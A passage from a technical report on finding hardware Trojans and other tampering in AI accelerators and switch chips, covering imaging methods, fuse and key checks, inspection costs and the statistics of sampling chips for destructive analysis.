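Better images do not solve the problem, because the typical patterns already average out most of the noise. If two cell types have vias in the same places, even a perfect image of the vias will show identical patterns. Image quality matters for pairs that are similar but not identical. On the 28 nm chip, the via-position method performed much better from the sixth most similar pair onwards, although those cells differ by only one via. The 65 nm chip has no identical pair, but its images have many bright flaws, and the method missed about half the replacements for two of the ten most similar pairs.

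Two cells with different functions must differ in their metal, their transistor gates or their doping. Exposing the lowest metal layer from the wiring side could distinguish some pairs, such as an inverter and a NOR gate that look similar at 40 nm. For the XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nm, Dorschel and colleagues expect little or no difference even in that layer. This is a prediction, because the dataset contains only back-side images. A laboratory with the full layout could check it before paying to expose the extra layer.

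Dorschel and colleagues also expect newer process nodes to be worse. Via patterns overlap more on average at 28 nm than at the older nodes, which they attribute to the more regular structure that tighter packing requires. The evidence for this trend is thin and comes almost entirely from the step from 40 to 28 nm, because the study covers one library per node, and the 90 nm library has an identical pair while the 65 nm library has none. Another foundry's 28 nm library could be better or worse. They also cite a study of a 55 nm library that found no identical patterns, although many cells looked alike there too. Nobody has published the same comparison for the nodes used in current AI accelerators.

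### Keeping lookalike cells out of the design

Designers can tell their software not to use certain cells. For the five identical pairs at 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues barred nine cell types, each in eight variants, from the processor design. This added 0.013% to area, 0.047% to timing and 0.022% to power. An attacker could still take the barred cells from the foundry's library, but no cell in the design would look like them, so a replacement would change the via pattern.

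The tested processor was small and had to run at only 50 MHz. A large accelerator with much tighter timing might incur more overhead, although the measured overhead is so low that even ten times as much would be acceptable in most products. The designer has to assess the library only once and can use the foundry's process kit instead of dissecting a chip. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to forbid any two cell types from sharing a via pattern.

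This remedy does not help with a chip that already exists, but the buyer can ask the designer or the laboratory to count the affected cells in the layout. On the 28 nm chip, the nine types account for about 9,600 of almost 1.5 million cells, or 0.7%. On a die with a billion cells, the same share would leave between six and seven million for the laboratory to examine by some other method. A laboratory that reports "all cells checked" should therefore state how many of them belong to types that are indistinguishable in the images.

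### Changes to the doping

Dopants, the impurities in the silicon, make a region n-type, with extra electrons, or p-type, with a shortage of them. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that changing the dopant type in parts of a few transistors can hold a logic gate's output constant. The metal, the transistor gates and the outlines of the doped regions stay the same, so comparing ordinary images with a layout or a trusted chip does not reveal the change.

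They applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for uses such as encryption keys. In the altered version, the attacker knows the values of most of the bits that should be unpredictable. If only 32 bits remain unpredictable, the attacker has about 4.3 billion numbers to try instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness from NIST, the US standards institute, and the altered design passed the generator's built-in self-test.

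Becker and colleagues thought a special setup might identify the dopants, but checking millions of transistors this way seemed impractical to them. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) reported that an electron microscope can show the difference if the laboratory first removes everything above the contacts (the lowest vias).

Their method is called passive voltage contrast. At a suitable voltage, the electron beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, which leaves the exposed contacts positively charged. If the doped silicon under a contact connects it to a large conducting region, electrons flow in and cancel most of the charge. If a junction between n-type and p-type silicon blocks the flow, the charge remains and pulls back some of the escaping electrons, so fewer reach the detector and the contact looks darker.

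The electron microscope distinguished all four combinations of dopant type and surrounding silicon. An ion beam distinguished some of them, and an optical microscope was almost useless. However, Sugawara and colleagues' presentation slides show that the sample was an array of 100 special test cells on a 180 nm chip, so they had not searched a product for an unknown change.

According to the slides, a small encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates, covering 0.4 mm² at 180 nm, would take 77 pictures at a magnification that identifies only one of the four combinations. Distinguishing all four would take four times the magnification and therefore up to 16 times as many pictures, or about 1,200. The laboratory also needs a chip with the contacts exposed and the doped silicon below them still intact.

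No published work appears to have imaged the doping of every transistor on a whole die. DiBattista and colleagues come closest with their 10 nm chip. Before removing the silicon, they used voltage contrast to locate the wells, the larger doped areas that contain the transistors. This helps distinguish the two types of transistor. However, the Trojans of Becker and colleagues alter smaller regions inside the wells and leave the wells themselves unchanged.

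Destructive techniques have been shown to detect even dopant-level Trojans in test cells, but Flashbots makes this claim without that limit, which overstates it for a complete chip. In 2015, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* called detection possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. Microscopes have become much faster since, but Dorschel and colleagues still expect uniformly good dopant images across an entire die to be costly and difficult to get.

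It is more realistic to examine the doping only in circuits where a few altered transistors would do the most damage, such as the random number generator and the logic that handles keys. The designer has to say where these circuits are. For single suspicious transistors, laboratories have slower instruments that measure doping more directly. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) mentions scanning capacitance and scanning spreading resistance microscopes, which can map the doping across a sample.

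### Small analog circuits and rerouted wires

A digital trigger that activates only after an event has happened many times needs a counter, which takes many gates. An analog trigger can do the same with a capacitor and a few transistors. The capacitor gains a little charge whenever a certain wire switches and slowly loses it, so it fills up only if the wire switches unusually often.

Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris simulated six versions of such a trigger for a 15 nm process in *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design* (2019). They judged that a published program that searches a circuit for suspicious capacitors would catch only one of the six, because it looks for a capacitor above a certain size in one arrangement.

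These circuits are small, but they consist of physical transistors and wires, so they should appear in images of the transistor layer, the contacts and the lowest wiring if the laboratory images the whole die, including the fillers. Chips also contain many legitimate capacitors that steady the supply voltage. These should connect only to power and ground, so an analyst who finds one connected to a signal wire should ask the designer why.

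Dense designs leave less room for additions, but a buyer should not rely on density to prevent them. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025), four teams totalling 23 designers hardened layouts for a 7 nm process, while three attackers tried to add Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses, even though the rules excluded the easy route through filler cells.

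Some alterations add no transistors. Wires that run side by side influence one another electrically, an effect called crosstalk. Designers normally try to keep it small, but Bidmeshki and colleagues describe an earlier study that rerouted existing wires in a 45 nm design to increase crosstalk. This gave a user extra privileges and, in another circuit, leaked data from an encryption unit.

Comparing the cells cannot reveal a rerouted wire, because every cell is correct. A netlist may not reveal it either, because it records which points a wire connects but not its route. The laboratory has to image every wiring layer and compare the shapes with the layout. If it has no layout, it can look for wires that run next to each other for suspiciously long distances, as proposed in the study on crosstalk.

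Analog sensors are also hard to verify from images because much of their behaviour depends on component values and physical effects. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes an attack activated by a carefully shaped physical signal from outside. The attack relies on effects already present in these sensors, such as an amplifier saturating when its input is too strong, so it can evade both visual inspection and the usual checks of digital circuits. This is mainly a concern for equipment that acts on sensor readings. A matching layout does not show that an analog circuit is safe, so an engineer has to measure how it responds to unusual inputs.

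### Changed material properties

A factory can also modify a chip without altering any outlines, by changing the dopant concentration or the thickness of the oxide, the insulator in a transistor. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to change the dopant concentration so that chips age faster. They consider its use limited because the attacker can hardly predict when a particular chip will fail.

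Some chips derive a secret key from tiny random differences in manufacture, using a circuit called a physical unclonable function. Flashbots suggests that changes to the doping or the oxide could make these differences less random and the keys easier to guess, even though the layout would still match everywhere.

Plan-view images are unlikely to establish whether a chip contains such an alteration. A cross-section can show the thickness of an oxide layer, but only at the place where the laboratory cuts, and ordinary variation between wafers will hide a small change. Electrical tests on many intact chips are more useful here. Accelerated ageing can reveal early wear, and if the designer provides access to the key-generating circuits, an examiner can check whether their outputs differ from chip to chip as much as they should.

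### Fuses

The layout shows where a chip's fuses are but not how the factory set them after manufacture. Setting a fuse may close a debugging port or restrict the chip to signed software. If somebody leaves such a fuse unset, the circuit can match its layout exactly and still be open to attack.

Traditional fuses are relatively large, and a microscope can often show whether they are blown. Many chips instead use antifuses, in which a high voltage breaks down a thin oxide layer. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive examined the antifuses of a 40 nm Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Set and unset bits looked the same in an ordinary electron microscope image, but imaging with a focused ion beam at very low current revealed the difference, again through passive voltage contrast.

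The team wanted to show that an attacker could steal keys, but an inspector could use the same technique to check settings. They estimated that a skilled person would need one to two weeks for the initial work, then one to two days to read a small amount of data from each further chip, and perhaps another day to read the whole array. Renting the machine costs about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes the readout as painstaking and expensive, and confirms that the company did not fix the weakness in the new version of the chip.

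The readout was also incomplete. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), a research paper by the same team, describes the technique, which shows two neighbouring bits as one combined value. A bright spot means that at least one of the two is set. If one is meant to be set, the inspector cannot tell from the image whether somebody has also set the other. The inspector also needs the maker's intended settings and a map of which bits each spot represents. The IOActive team worked out this map from chips they had programmed themselves.

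Software can usually read at least some fuses on an intact chip in minutes, and the buyer can run it on every chip they own. Since fuse settings can vary from chip to chip, these readings are much better evidence about the installed machines than an ion-beam image of a chip destroyed in the analysis. However, the readings come from the chip itself, which may have been altered, so it makes sense to confirm the most important settings by testing the chip's behaviour, for example by trying to connect to the debugging port.

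### Stored keys

A secret key may be stored in the correct fuses and still give no protection because someone else has a copy. Flashbots points out that a party that generates the key outside the chip and then writes it in can keep a copy, which changes nothing on the die. Whoever holds the copy can decrypt messages meant for the chip or imitate it, so the signed responses that help to identify a chip before the laboratory opens it become weaker evidence.

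A microscope cannot reveal whether someone has copied a chip's key, so the protection has to come from how the chip gets it. Flashbots prefers designs that generate the key on the chip, ideally after delivery, so that earlier handlers cannot record it. The inspector can then check the circuit that generates the key and test the quality of its random numbers. These tests can miss an alteration, since the altered Intel-based generator passed them.

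### Firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls much of what it does. Some of it may be in permanent read-only memory, whose contents the factory normally builds into the die's layers, so a full comparison with the layout covers that part. The rest can change after manufacture and is often stored outside the die. The Raspberry Pi microcontroller, for instance, has no flash memory of its own and normally loads its firmware from separate flash memory.

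The simplest check is to compare the hash of the installed firmware with that of an approved version. Many secure processors can also report what they have loaded and sign the report with a key built into the hardware (remote attestation). The report identifies the running firmware, but someone still has to audit the code to determine whether it is harmless. Flashbots notes that outsiders cannot audit the microcode behind SGX and TDX, Intel's systems for protecting programs from the computer's owner. The report is also only as reliable as the key that signs it and the circuit that prepares it, which a destructive check can help verify.

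### Flaws in the approved design

Raspberry Pi's microcontroller also shows that a chip can match its approved design and still be insecure. The company had invited people to attack the chip, and outside researchers found that cutting the power while the chip was reading its fuses created a security weakness. The company later changed the circuitry around the fuses to correct it.

Deliberate backdoors in the design are harder to find this way, because whoever adds them will try to keep ordinary attacks from triggering them. Design review therefore remains the main defence.

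Measurements on a running chip can provide some evidence about alterations that images do not show. Ashok and colleagues used magnetic fields for this, and *Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes imaging a chip's logic states with a laser to find dormant malicious hardware. In principle, this method could distinguish a buffer from an inverter, because the two have opposite outputs for the same input. But light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about a micrometre, so on an advanced chip one laser spot may cover several cells.

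| Alteration | Visible in ordinary images? | Complementary test |
|---|---|---|
| Cell replaced by one with identical vias | No, from the back side | Images of the lowest metal or the doping; tests of the affected function |
| Dopant type changed in a few transistors | No | Voltage contrast at the contacts, limited to critical circuits |
| Small analog trigger | Yes, if the images cover transistors, contacts and lowest wiring | Tracing what each capacitor connects to |
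| Existing wires rerouted to increase crosstalk | Only on the wiring layers | Comparison of wire shapes with the layout; search for long parallel wires |
| Changed dopant concentration or oxide thickness | No | Electrical and ageing tests on many chips; cross-sections |
| Wrong fuse settings | Often for blown fuses, not for antifuses | Electronic readout of every chip; ion-beam voltage contrast |
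| Copied secret key | No | None on the die; key generation on the chip after delivery |
| Malicious firmware | No, except in permanent read-only memory | Hash comparison, remote attestation and a code audit |
| Flaw or backdoor in the approved design | Present, but it matches the layout | Review of the circuit description and netlist; invited attacks |

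## Time, cost and feasibility for AI accelerators and switch chips

A laboratory can only find alterations in the parts of a chip it has imaged. In the four-chip study, this meant searching one or two square millimetres per chip. The main die of an AI accelerator can be 400 to 850 times that size, with much finer wiring, so a buyer has to decide how much analysis to pay for. The laboratory can identify the die, inspect one block of the circuit, image one layer of the whole die, or image every layer and recover the netlist. Identification costs a few thousand dollars. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a full netlist recovery on a current accelerator.

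### The dies inside current products

The compute die of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator measures 814 mm² and has 80 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it in a customised process called 4N (NVIDIA, 2022). The die is close to the largest that a factory can print in one piece, about 858 mm² according to a magazine article carried by Readly (2024). A designer who wants many more transistors therefore has to join several dies in one package.

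The same article reports that the H100's successor, Blackwell, has 208 billion transistors on two dies. NVIDIA describes the next generation, Rubin, as having two dies at the size limit with 336 billion transistors in total, but does not give their area or process node. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 mm² and the process at 3 nm.

AMD launched its competing accelerator, the MI455X, on 23 July 2026. It has 320 billion transistors and 12 stacks of memory, and its dies are made in TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm processes. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists eight compute dies at 2 nm and two dies at 3 nm that handle memory and cache.

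Switch chips connect the accelerators to one another, and their makers disclose less about them. Broadcom's *High Performance Ethernet* (2025) describes the Tomahawk 5 as a single die. Its successor, the Tomahawk 6, has a 3 nm core die surrounded by smaller dies for the high-speed connections, according to an interview with Broadcom's product manager in Gazettabyte. The latest Tomahawk with a publicly available transistor count is the 7 nm Tomahawk 4, which has more than 31 billion transistors according to TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip*.

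| Product | Process node | Transistors | Main dies | Area of a main die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 4N (5 nm family) | 80 billion | 1 | 814 mm² |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 4 nm | 208 billion | 2 | Not stated |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 3 nm | 336 billion | 2 | About 800 mm² |
| AMD MI455X | 2 nm and 3 nm | 320 billion | 8 compute, 2 memory and cache | Not stated |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 5 nm | Not stated | 1 | Not stated |
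| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 3 nm | Not stated | 1 core die, plus connection dies | Not stated |

Dividing a product into several dies can make it easier to analyze. Smaller dies are easier to keep flat, and if the eight compute dies in the MI455X share one design, a single package provides eight copies to analyze. The Tomahawk 6 comes in two versions with the same core die, so one analysis of that die can apply to both.

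AMD joins some of its dies by hybrid bonding, which fuses the copper pads of one die directly to those of another. This leaves no solder or underfill between the dies for a laboratory to dissolve, so it will probably have to grind one die away to reach the other.

### Imaging one layer of an H100

Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to image 0.962 mm² of their 28 nm chip, or 37.4 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one layer of the H100's die would take

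814 × 37.4 ≈ 30,400 hours

or about 3.5 years of uninterrupted imaging. The rates for their other chips give anything from 1.2 years (65 nm) to 4.7 years (40 nm). Comparing the cells would add about 3,400 hours of computing at the 28 nm rate, but many computers can share that work.

A faster scan is possible. With 4 nm pixels and 100 nanoseconds per pixel, the formula for imaging time gives

814 mm² ÷ (4 nm)² ≈ 5.1 × 10¹³ pixels

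5.1 × 10¹³ × 100 ns ≈ 5.1 million seconds

which is 59 days of beam time. At one byte per pixel, the pictures take up 51 terabytes.

A dwell time of 100 nanoseconds per pixel is optimistic for a single beam. The pace of the 28 nm study was equivalent to more than 2 microseconds per 4 nm pixel. Cutting the dwell time from 1 microsecond to 100 nanoseconds roughly triples the noise unless the operator strengthens the beam. Pixels of 4 nm may also be too coarse for the finest layers of a 2 nm chip. With 2 nm pixels, the same die would take 236 days and produce about 200 terabytes.

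Imaging is much faster with a multi-beam microscope. Zheng and colleagues cite an effective rate of 0.19 gigapixels per second for a long run with 61 beams, and at that rate the layer takes 3.1 days. The table also shows the times for 24 layers, the number in the 45 nm chip described earlier, though a current accelerator probably has more.

| Imaging rate | One layer of 814 mm² | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
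| Rate of the 28 nm study | 3.5 years | 83 years |
| One beam, 4 nm pixels, 100 ns each | 59 days | 3.9 years |
| 61 beams, effective rate of a long run | 3.1 days | 74 days |
| 91 beams, peak rate | 8 hours | 8 days |

The multi-beam rates come from imaging brain tissue, and a chip layer may take longer. Imaging both of Rubin's compute dies would double all the times. Still, if a laboratory has a multi-beam microscope and can expose the layer cleanly, microscope time no longer rules out imaging a whole accelerator die.

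### From pictures of every layer to a netlist

Imaging 24 layers at 4 nm per pixel produces 1.2 petabytes of data. Imaging the upper 12 layers at 16 nm per pixel would reduce the data to about 650 terabytes and the multi-beam imaging time to 40 days.

Removing the layers may then take longer than imaging them. With the focused ion beam that Principe and colleagues used, each layer of an H100 die would have to be milled in about 1,270 fields, which would take six to nine days. A broad ion beam is much faster, but it is hard to keep even across the die's 814 mm².

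The wire-recognition program SAMSEM takes 61 hours per square millimetre on one H100 processor, so it would need more than five and a half years to process a single wiring layer of an H100 die. An AI data center could finish the layer in about four days by using 500 of these processors.

People have to check false alarms by hand. If the H100 averages ten transistors per cell, which is a rough guess, it has about eight billion cells. At the 28 nm chip's lowest false-alarm rate, 74 per million cells, comparing the H100 with its layout would raise about 590,000 false alarms. At ten seconds each, checking them would take one reviewer 1,640 hours, or 41 working weeks, which is feasible for a small team.

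In the earlier hypothetical example, correcting a recovered netlist of a million nets took 600 hours. At that rate, correcting five billion nets would take three million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 people.

Repetition in the design reduces this work. The full H100 die has 144 copies of its basic processing unit, according to NVIDIA, although the products on sale use at most 132 of them. The analyst can correct the netlist of one copy carefully and then check that the others match it. The laboratory still has to image all 144, because an attacker could alter just one. The circuits outside these units need separate treatment. But a buyer who can obtain the layout should not pay for a full netlist, since checking for tampering by comparing the images with the layout takes far less work.

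### What laboratories charge

Public prices exist mostly for the simple steps. The SPADE Center's *Equipment List* (2024), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, lists prices of HK$160 to HK$920 (about $20 to $120) for opening a package by hand and HK$150 to HK$320 ($19 to $41) for etching away one layer. These prices don't apply to accelerators, because the center etches only chips with two metal layers and says it cannot open ball-grid packages by hand. Accelerators and switch chips normally come in these packages, which have solder balls underneath. The center charges HK$1,050 ($135) an hour for grinding, polishing or cutting a cross-section.

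ETRI's *Price List for Property Analysis / Packaging* (2024), from a Korean government research institute, lists a simple silicon cross-section at 240,000 won (about $175). An initial session on the electron microscope costs 60,000 won ($44), and each further half hour 44,000 won ($32). CAMP's *Pricing*, an undated list from a laboratory at Montana Technological University, gives $198 an hour for electron microscopy. These prices come from research institutions, and a commercial laboratory that must guarantee confidentiality will probably charge more.

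The only public price for extracting a complete circuit is weak evidence. ReversePCB's *Professional IC Reverse Engineering & Technical Analysis*, an undated sales page, quotes $5,000 and up for a basic structural analysis and $50,000 to more than $200,000 for full circuit extraction at advanced nodes. It lists one to three days for opening a simple package and two to twelve weeks for a netlist. The chips it describes are mostly microcontrollers and small programmable devices. At CAMP's rate, $200,000 would buy about 1,000 hours of microscope time. A single-beam microscope needs more than that to image one layer of an H100, even at 100 nanoseconds per pixel, so the quote cannot cover a whole accelerator.

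TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*, also undated, says a high-level teardown may take weeks and a full circuit extraction several months. It gives no prices and doesn't say what size of chip these times are for.

There appears to be no public hourly price for a multi-beam microscope either. If one costs ten times as much per hour as CAMP's microscope, imaging a layer in 3.1 days would cost about $150,000. Imaging the same layer with a single-beam microscope would take 59 days and cost $280,000 at CAMP's hourly price, or $6 million at the slower pace of the 28 nm study.

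The table applies these prices to a die the size of the H100's. Every entry is an estimate, and the prices exclude the cost of the destroyed chips. The price for the block assumes an area of 1 mm², 24 layers and a single beam that spends 1 microsecond on each pixel. The lower figure assumes 16 nm pixels for the upper half of the layers.

| | Die identification | One chosen block | One layer of the whole die | All layers with netlist |
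|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1–3 weeks | 1–3 months | 3–6 months | Several years |
| Price | $3,000–5,000 | $45,000–85,000 for microscope time, plus staff | $150,000–280,000 for microscope time, plus staff | $3.5–6.7 million for microscope time, plus staff |
| Equipment | Grinder, optical and electron microscopes | The same, plus a focused ion beam and xenon difluoride etching | Whole-die delayering equipment, preferably a multi-beam microscope | The same, plus a computing cluster and up to a petabyte or more of storage |
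| Staff | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–8 | Dozens, and many more to correct a full netlist |
| Chips used | 1–2 | 3–5 | 2–4 | 5–10 |

Identification would cost an estimated $3,200, assuming eight hours of grinding and four hours of cross-sectioning at the SPADE Center's rates, and eight hours of microscopy at CAMP's. That is close to ReversePCB's starting price.

Buying the equipment instead of renting it makes sense only for an organisation that will use it constantly. Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of sample preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars, and observe that this concentrates practical work in national security and supply-chain assurance. IOActive estimates that renting a focused ion beam with an operator costs two or three times as much as renting the machine alone.

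A buyer can spend less on chips for analysis by using accelerators that have already failed. A large fleet produces them regularly, and a processor with a dead memory stack usually still has an intact compute die. Failed accelerators are good material for cross-sections and practice. They can also provide evidence of whether a mask was altered, as long as the laboratory can show that their dies came from the masks in question.

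### Published research lags behind production

Karadağ and colleagues plotted the smallest process node in each of 40 papers on recovering circuits from chips. Most cover nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFET nodes, where each transistor's gate wraps around three sides of a thin, upright silicon fin. None covers gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the silicon.

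Every accelerator and switch chip in the table of products is made with a more advanced process than the chips analyzed in a typical paper. The H100 and the Tomahawk 5 have FinFETs, and the compute dies of the MI455X use TSMC's first gate-all-around process, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026).

The survey concludes that current nodes cannot be properly verified, but it may understate what laboratories can do. Another 39 papers did not disclose their node, and the survey left out technical reports, work that had not been peer-reviewed and some paywalled papers. Military and commercial laboratories, which have the best equipment, seldom publish.

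The 10 nm work by DiBattista and colleagues shows that a well-funded team can expose the lowest layers of a FinFET chip from the back. But they note that the failure analysis industry's technology roadmap lists full-chip delayering as a significant challenge, so failure analysts don't regard it as routine even on chips much smaller than an accelerator.

TechInsights sells floor plan analyses of the H100 die (*NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process*) and the 5 nm switch die in the Tomahawk 5 (*Broadcom BCM78900 StrataXGS Tomahawk 5 Ethernet Switch TSMC N5 HPC FinFET Process*). These analyses are good evidence that the company can open the packages and expose the dies, but they do not check individual gates.

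TechInsights says it can determine whether a newer chip has FinFET or gate-all-around transistors. One cross-section is enough for that. The company also offers circuit extraction, but it does not say in its general description that it has extracted a whole logic die at 3 nm or 2 nm. A buyer should ask for the largest area the laboratory has exposed at the relevant node, the percentage of that area that was usable, and sample images.

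Images of a small delayered region look as impressive as images of a whole die, so the difference in area is easy to miss. Thermo Fisher Scientific shows an advanced logic chip delayered over an area of 200 × 200 µm, and the H100 die is about 20,000 times as large. A small area is enough for an engineer looking for a failed transistor, who usually knows roughly where it is and can try again on another chip. Someone searching for an alteration that could be anywhere has to examine the whole die. A method that works on 99% of it still leaves 8 mm² unexamined, which is more than the combined area of all four chips in the 28 to 90 nm study.

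Gate-all-around transistors may be less of an obstacle than their absence from the literature suggests. Their gates, contacts and wires still form a pattern that a microscope can record, and this pattern largely determines what a cell does. The silicon sheets are stacked, so a view from above or below shows only one, and the laboratory needs a cross-section to count them. Finer dimensions and thinner layers are probably a bigger obstacle.

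### Power wiring on the back side

Moving the power wiring to the back of the die changes the analysis more fundamentally. In a conventional chip, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. Some of the newest processes, including Intel's 18A, put the power wires underneath the transistors, where there used to be only silicon. This leaves more room for signal wires above.

The usual route from the back, by grinding and etching with xenon difluoride vapour, depends on there being silicon on the back of the chip. If a power network is in the way, the laboratory must first remove several layers of metal and insulation one by one, and it can't use a vapour that attacks only silicon to do so. Getting the first image of the cells then takes more steps, each of which could damage the chip. Infrared light can't show the floor plan through the metal either.

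Chips with wiring on the back are harder to analyze from the front. To build that wiring, the factory has to thin the wafer until it is too fragile to handle, so it bonds the finished front to a supporting wafer. A laboratory that wants to start with the signal wiring must remove this support and then work down through all the signal layers to the transistors.

The comparison also has to cover the layers on the back, where an attacker could interfere with the power supply of a particular circuit. The vertical connections between the power wiring and the transistors will change how the cells look from the back, so analysts will need new reference images. However, separate power and signal layers should make each easier to interpret. TSMC's first 2 nm process, which AMD uses for the MI455X, keeps the power wiring on the front, so many AI buyers will face this problem only with later products.

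### X-ray imaging as an alternative

X-raying the whole die would make delayering unnecessary. The most promising technique is ptychography, in which a narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in small, overlapping steps. At each step, a detector records how the sample scatters the beam, and software calculates an image that fits all the recordings. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image in which the wires and vias of every layer are already aligned.

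The beam must be extremely coherent (orderly) and bright. At this resolution, that requires the synchrotron that Dorschel and colleagues mention or a similarly large machine. DiBattista and colleagues think advanced chips often have features too small and wiring layers too numerous for X-ray techniques.

Ptychography at synchrotrons has resolved details of a few nanometres in commercial chips, but the sharpest images cover pieces only micrometres across. Larger pieces take longer or come out less sharp. If a synchrotron could image a square 40 µm on a side in one day, which is probably generous at the resolution needed here, the H100 die would take almost 1,400 years, because it contains about 509,000 such squares. The amount of data would also be a problem. A block of 814 mm² and 5 µm deep contains about 64 quadrillion cubes 4 nm on a side, over 50 times the number of pixels in 24 surface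 images.

The method also leaves a packaged accelerator inoperable. The operator has to rotate the sample to image it from all sides, but a wide die absorbs too much of the beam when it is edge-on to it. Researchers therefore either cut out a small piece or thin the die and tilt it so that the beam always passes through at an angle.

X-rays are more useful for examining a spot that is already suspect. If the images of one chip show an odd arrangement of vias, a synchrotron could image the same spot on a second chip in three dimensions, without the risk that polishing will smear the evidence. The buyer has to apply for time at the facility, and its rules on publishing results may not suit a confidential investigation.

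### Inspecting only the critical blocks

Most buyers can afford to examine only a few blocks of a chip in detail. Ilhan and colleagues find that no single technique protects a chip sufficiently, and they recommend matching the level of assurance to how critical each chip is. The same reasoning can apply within a chip, where the obvious candidates for detailed examination are the circuits that store keys, generate random numbers, check firmware signatures and open the debugging ports. On a switch, the circuits that can copy traffic to another port deserve the same attention.

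Checking only the cells of a 1 mm² block, from the back, takes 17 hours of single-beam imaging, which costs about $3,400 at CAMP's rate. Patel and colleagues chose this kind of target, exposing only the communication block of their 45 nm chip. The area is small enough that the laboratory can also scan more slowly, image a second chip and, perhaps, image the doping.

Without coordinates from the designer, a floor plan analysis may not locate a security circuit that takes up a tiny fraction of the die. The circuit may not form a separate block. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's have no hardware security module, a self-contained unit for keys and cryptography. NVIDIA's accelerators instead have a "GPU System Processor" with a broader role. A processor with many duties is larger and has more connections to the rest of the chip, which makes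 it harder to decide where the inspection can stop.

An attacker who can guess which blocks the laboratory will examine can put a Trojan elsewhere. For instance, a circuit just outside the key store could tap the wires that carry a key to the encryption unit, and every cell in the key store would still match the layout. The inspection should therefore follow the most sensitive signals from each block to their destinations, including the wires and buffers in between.

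Adding randomly chosen areas helps only a little. If the laboratory examines a random 8 mm² of an H100 die, about 1% of its area, it has about a 1% chance of finding a Trojan packed into one small spot. If the Trojan consists of ten altered cells scattered independently across the die, the chance of finding at least one is still only about 10%, even if the laboratory detects every altered cell in the areas it examines.

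Partial inspection is much more convincing when the buyer wants to confirm that a particular mechanism exists and has not been weakened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers agreements under which AI chips would contain mechanisms that enforce or report on limits. It proposes that international inspectors evaluate the designs and confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips implement them. Verifying every layer of each selected accelerator could take years, while checking only the mechanism and the signals by which it controls the rest of the chip might take a few months. The inspectors would still have to consider whether another circuit could bypass the mechanism.

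A designer can make destructive analysis much easier by moving the security functions to a separate chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests separating the hardware that runs AI from the hardware that verifies it, because combining them on one chip forces a compromise between performance and security. Even at the slow rate of the 28 nm study, a laboratory could image the whole of a 4 mm² security chip made at 28 nm in about 150 hours (six days) per layer. However, the accelerator would remain largely unchecked, and the security chip can protect only what passes through it.

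## How many chips to destroy and what a clean result shows

Imaging one layer of an accelerator die costs at least $150,000 in microscope time by the estimate above, so most buyers will destroy a handful of chips and use them to judge the thousands still in service. How far they can trust that judgement depends on how many chips in the lot carry an alteration and on whether the laboratory would notice it. (The lot is the set of chips about which the sample is meant to tell something.)

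### The chance of missing every altered chip

Suppose a buyer has 20 switch chips, two of them with a Trojan, and sends three at random to a laboratory that never misses a Trojan. The probability that the first chip is clean is 18/20. If it is, 17 of the remaining 19 are clean, so the probability for the second is 17/19, and for the third it is 16/18. Multiplying these gives the buyer a 72% chance of getting three clean reports, even though one chip in ten is bad.

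For a lot of N chips with D altered ones, the chance that n randomly drawn chips are all clean is

P = C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. Small lots do badly under it. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two bad chips, the buyer of 20 would have to destroy 16 and would have four left to use.

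In a lot much larger than the sample, removing a few chips hardly changes the mix, so every draw has about the same chance, D/N, of picking an altered one. A real laboratory finds the alteration on such a chip only with probability s, its sensitivity. Each examined chip therefore leads to a discovery with probability s·D/N, and the chance that n chips lead to none is

P ≈ (1 − s·D/N)ⁿ

Setting P to 5% and solving for D/N gives the altered share that a clean sample excludes at 95% confidence.

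| Clean chips | Excluded share, perfect sensitivity | Excluded share, half sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% | None |
| 10 | Above 26% | Above 52% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% | Above 19% |
| 100 | Above 3% | Above 6% |
| 299 | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| 598 | Above 0.5% | Above 1% |

Three clean chips are weak evidence even from a perfect laboratory, because more than half the lot could still be bad. If the laboratory detects the alteration in only half of the chips that carry it, three clean results can't even rule out that the whole lot is altered, because the laboratory would still miss the alteration in all three chips one time in eight. For samples of 30 or more and perfect sensitivity, dividing 3 by the number of clean chips gives nearly the same answers as the table.

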